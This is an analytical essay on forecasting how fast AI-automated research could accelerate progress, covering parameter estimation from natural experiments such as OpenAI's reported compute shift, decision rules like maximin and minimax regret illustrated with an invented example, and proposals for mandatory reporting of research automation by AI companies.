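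For the loop gain, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that measures how much productivity rises with model capability. Participants could work with an older model instead of no AI, which keen users might accept more readily. The earlier calibration put the average benefit at 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a threshold of about 15% when r is 1. If output varied as much as before, distinguishing 9% from 15% would take almost 900 tasks per model for two models one point apart, and about 54 for two models four points apart (own calculation). The wider gap makes the trial more practical but gives only an average, so the trial could miss a benefit that rises from point to point. The analyst would still have to convert the gain in people's productivity into a gain in research effort.

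### What OpenAI's hundredfold rise could reveal

In July, OpenAI's announcement of a new model family, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This jump in AI labour is a natural experiment because it interrupts the steady growth that left λ, β and σ undetermined.

If research effort jumps and nothing else changes, λ follows from the immediate change in the pace of progress:

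λ = log(speed-up of progress) / log(rise in research effort)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts to grow twice as fast. Then λ is 1 if effort doubled and 0.5 if it quadrupled. With r at 1.39, a tenfold speed-up after full automation would take 23 months in the first case and 44 in the second (own calculation).

The announcement did not give the share, so outsiders cannot tell how much research effort rose or how much compute the coding agents took from experiments. OpenAI also reported that internal token use by AI agents grew about 22-fold over the same period, much less than 100-fold. The figures may differ because they cover different teams or because newer models use more compute per token. OpenAI cautioned that measures of adoption do not show how much research progress AI produces.

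Even exact figures for AI labour might not distinguish a low σ from a low λ. Suppose labour rises tenfold, compute for experiments stays the same and progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. With a weight of 59% on compute, this fits both σ = 0.5 with λ = 1 and σ = 1 with λ = 0.49. If experimental compute soon rose tenfold too, we could tell the two cases apart, because progress would speed up a further 6.3-fold in the first and only 1.9-fold in the second (own calculation).

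To use such a break, a researcher would need monthly figures for staff, experimental compute and AI labour from well before the jump, a consistent measure of algorithmic efficiency, and some evidence of how much useful research the agents did. OpenAI probably ran more agents because its models had improved, but whatever improved the models may also have sped up research in other ways. Comparing teams that adopted agents at different times would help if their progress would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Manski calls this common assumption questionable.

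Companies have good commercial reasons to keep these figures private. METR saw comparable data at Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR found most informative. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would hide each company's strategy, but they would also smooth out the jumps that make the data useful if companies adopted agents at different times.

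An auditor could instead work with each company's private figures and publish only the estimate of λ. The formula needs only ratios, so the published result would not reveal how many chips or agents a company has. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust the company's records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they fear government intervention, and that they may classify the same work differently.

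### Three rules for choosing under uncertainty

Governments may have to act before any of this evidence arrives. Suppose current evidence is consistent with both a slow and a fast takeoff, and a government must choose between expensive preparations now and waiting. In this invented example, outcomes are scored from 0 (disaster) to 100 (the best possible result). *Regret* is how many points lower an action scores than the best action for the takeoff that actually happens.

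| Action | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 70 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Preparing costs 30 points if takeoff is slow, because it delays useful technology. It gains 20 if takeoff is fast, when it helps but does not prevent most of the damage. Neither action is better in both cases, so the choice depends on the rule:

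- *Maximin* chooses the action with the better worst score. Preparing guarantees at least 20 and waiting guarantees nothing, so the government prepares.
- *Minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest regret is smaller. Waiting can cost 20 points compared with the best choice and preparing can cost 30, so the government waits.
- *Averaging over a prior* chooses the action with the higher expected score. The government prepares if it puts the probability of a fast takeoff above 60%, and waits if it puts it below.

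Maximin ignores how much preparing lowers the slow-takeoff score, as long as that score stays above 20. It would still choose preparing if the score fell from 100 to 21 instead of 70. Minimax regret takes that loss into account, but adding an option that the government rejects can change its choice between the other options. Suppose the government could also choose a crash programme that scores 0 in a slow takeoff and 60 in a fast one. The largest regret would then be 40 for preparing, 60 for waiting and 100 for the crash programme, so minimax regret would switch from waiting to preparing (own calculation).

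Averaging avoids both problems but requires a probability, and the data cannot provide one for the part of the prior that is never updated. Manski claims only that each of the three rules is a reasonable way to choose, not that any of them is optimal.

A government may also be able to prepare partially. In Manski's analysis of medical treatments, a planner choosing between two treatments minimises the largest regret by giving each to some of the patients. The same reasoning applies here if costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amount of preparation. Doing 40% of the preparation then limits regret to 12 points in both cases (own calculation). *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) applies the same rule to a random choice between two actions, and finds that when the better action is unknown, the rule always gives each some chance of being chosen. Few voters would accept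 a national policy chosen at random, so partial preparation is more practical.

Minimax regret also gives some guidance on how much to rely on weak evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) considers an experiment whose result may not carry over to the setting where the policy will apply. The planner should follow the result if the possible mismatch is small relative to sampling error, follow it only with some probability if the mismatch is larger, and ignore it if the mismatch is very large. A σ estimated for today's mix of staff and chips may therefore deserve much weight in decisions about the next year but very little in decisions about a world with millions of AI researchers.

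Climate economists also have to choose between models that the data cannot rank. In earlier work by Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio, a planner minimises regret across six climate models without assigning them probabilities. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) adds uncertainty about how much weight to give future generations. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares 100 model structures and combines two of the rules, averaging over the parameters within each structure and minimising the largest regret across structures. A planner could do the same for takeoff by averaging over r, for which there is some evidence, and minimising the largest regret across models with σ above and below 1.

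All these methods can fail if the truth is missing from the list of possibilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think any of the six climate models is correct, and suggests including a residual state for possibilities that nobody has described. The same applies to models of takeoff, most of which share one law of motion. But a planner who includes a residual state still has to decide how good or bad each action would be in it.

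### Are reporting rules worth their cost?

A government can also try to find out which takeoff is coming before it commits itself. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard measures of research automation to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover possible bottlenecks, the division of research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, the share of research done by AI, the pace of progress, and the oversight of AI systems inside the company. Existing laws and codes either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues also suggest stronger measures, such as having outsiders test a new system before the company uses it internally, or placing auditors inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants.

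In the example above, suppose that reporting lowers the score by 3 points whether takeoff is fast or slow, and reveals the speed in time to choose the right action. The largest regret is then 3 points, compared with 12 for partial preparation and 20 for waiting. Reporting also raises the expected score for anyone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff between 15% and 90%. People with very different priors can therefore agree on reporting even if they disagree about whether to prepare. Under maximin, however, reporting is not worthwhile, because the worst case is a fast takeoff with preparations in place, and reporting lowers its score from 20 to 17 (own calculation).

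These figures assume that the reports settle the question in time. If they do so in only half of cases, reporting is worthwhile only for people whose probability is between 30% and 80%. If the government then makes partial preparations whenever the reports fail, the largest regret is 9 points (own calculation).

There are good reasons to expect some failures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their measures show only automation that has already happened. If AI did nearly all of the research but one human task still limited the pace, automating that task could speed up progress sharply while the measures hardly changed. Annual reports would also be almost useless if progress could become ten times faster within ten months, which is near the fast end of the range considered earlier.

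The direct costs of reporting accounting data look modest, but companies would have to build systems to classify how they use compute, and a leak could give competitors valuable secrets. Chan and colleagues would spare smaller companies by applying the stronger requirements mainly to those at the frontier or above some threshold of capability. They also recognise that governments could abuse some of the powers they propose, for example by using a badly designed rule for slowing research to hold back every company except a favoured one. Reporting alone would not give officials that power, but the information could help them favour one company.

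Chan and colleagues recommend making plans in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Such plans matter because, in the example, a report has no value unless it can change what the government does. A government could decide beforehand which preparations to start if, say, the estimated loop gain rose above 1, and how confident in that estimate it would need to be. Data on how research spending is divided seems the best to collect first, because companies already hold much of it and it is relevant to the loop gain, the weight of labour and r.
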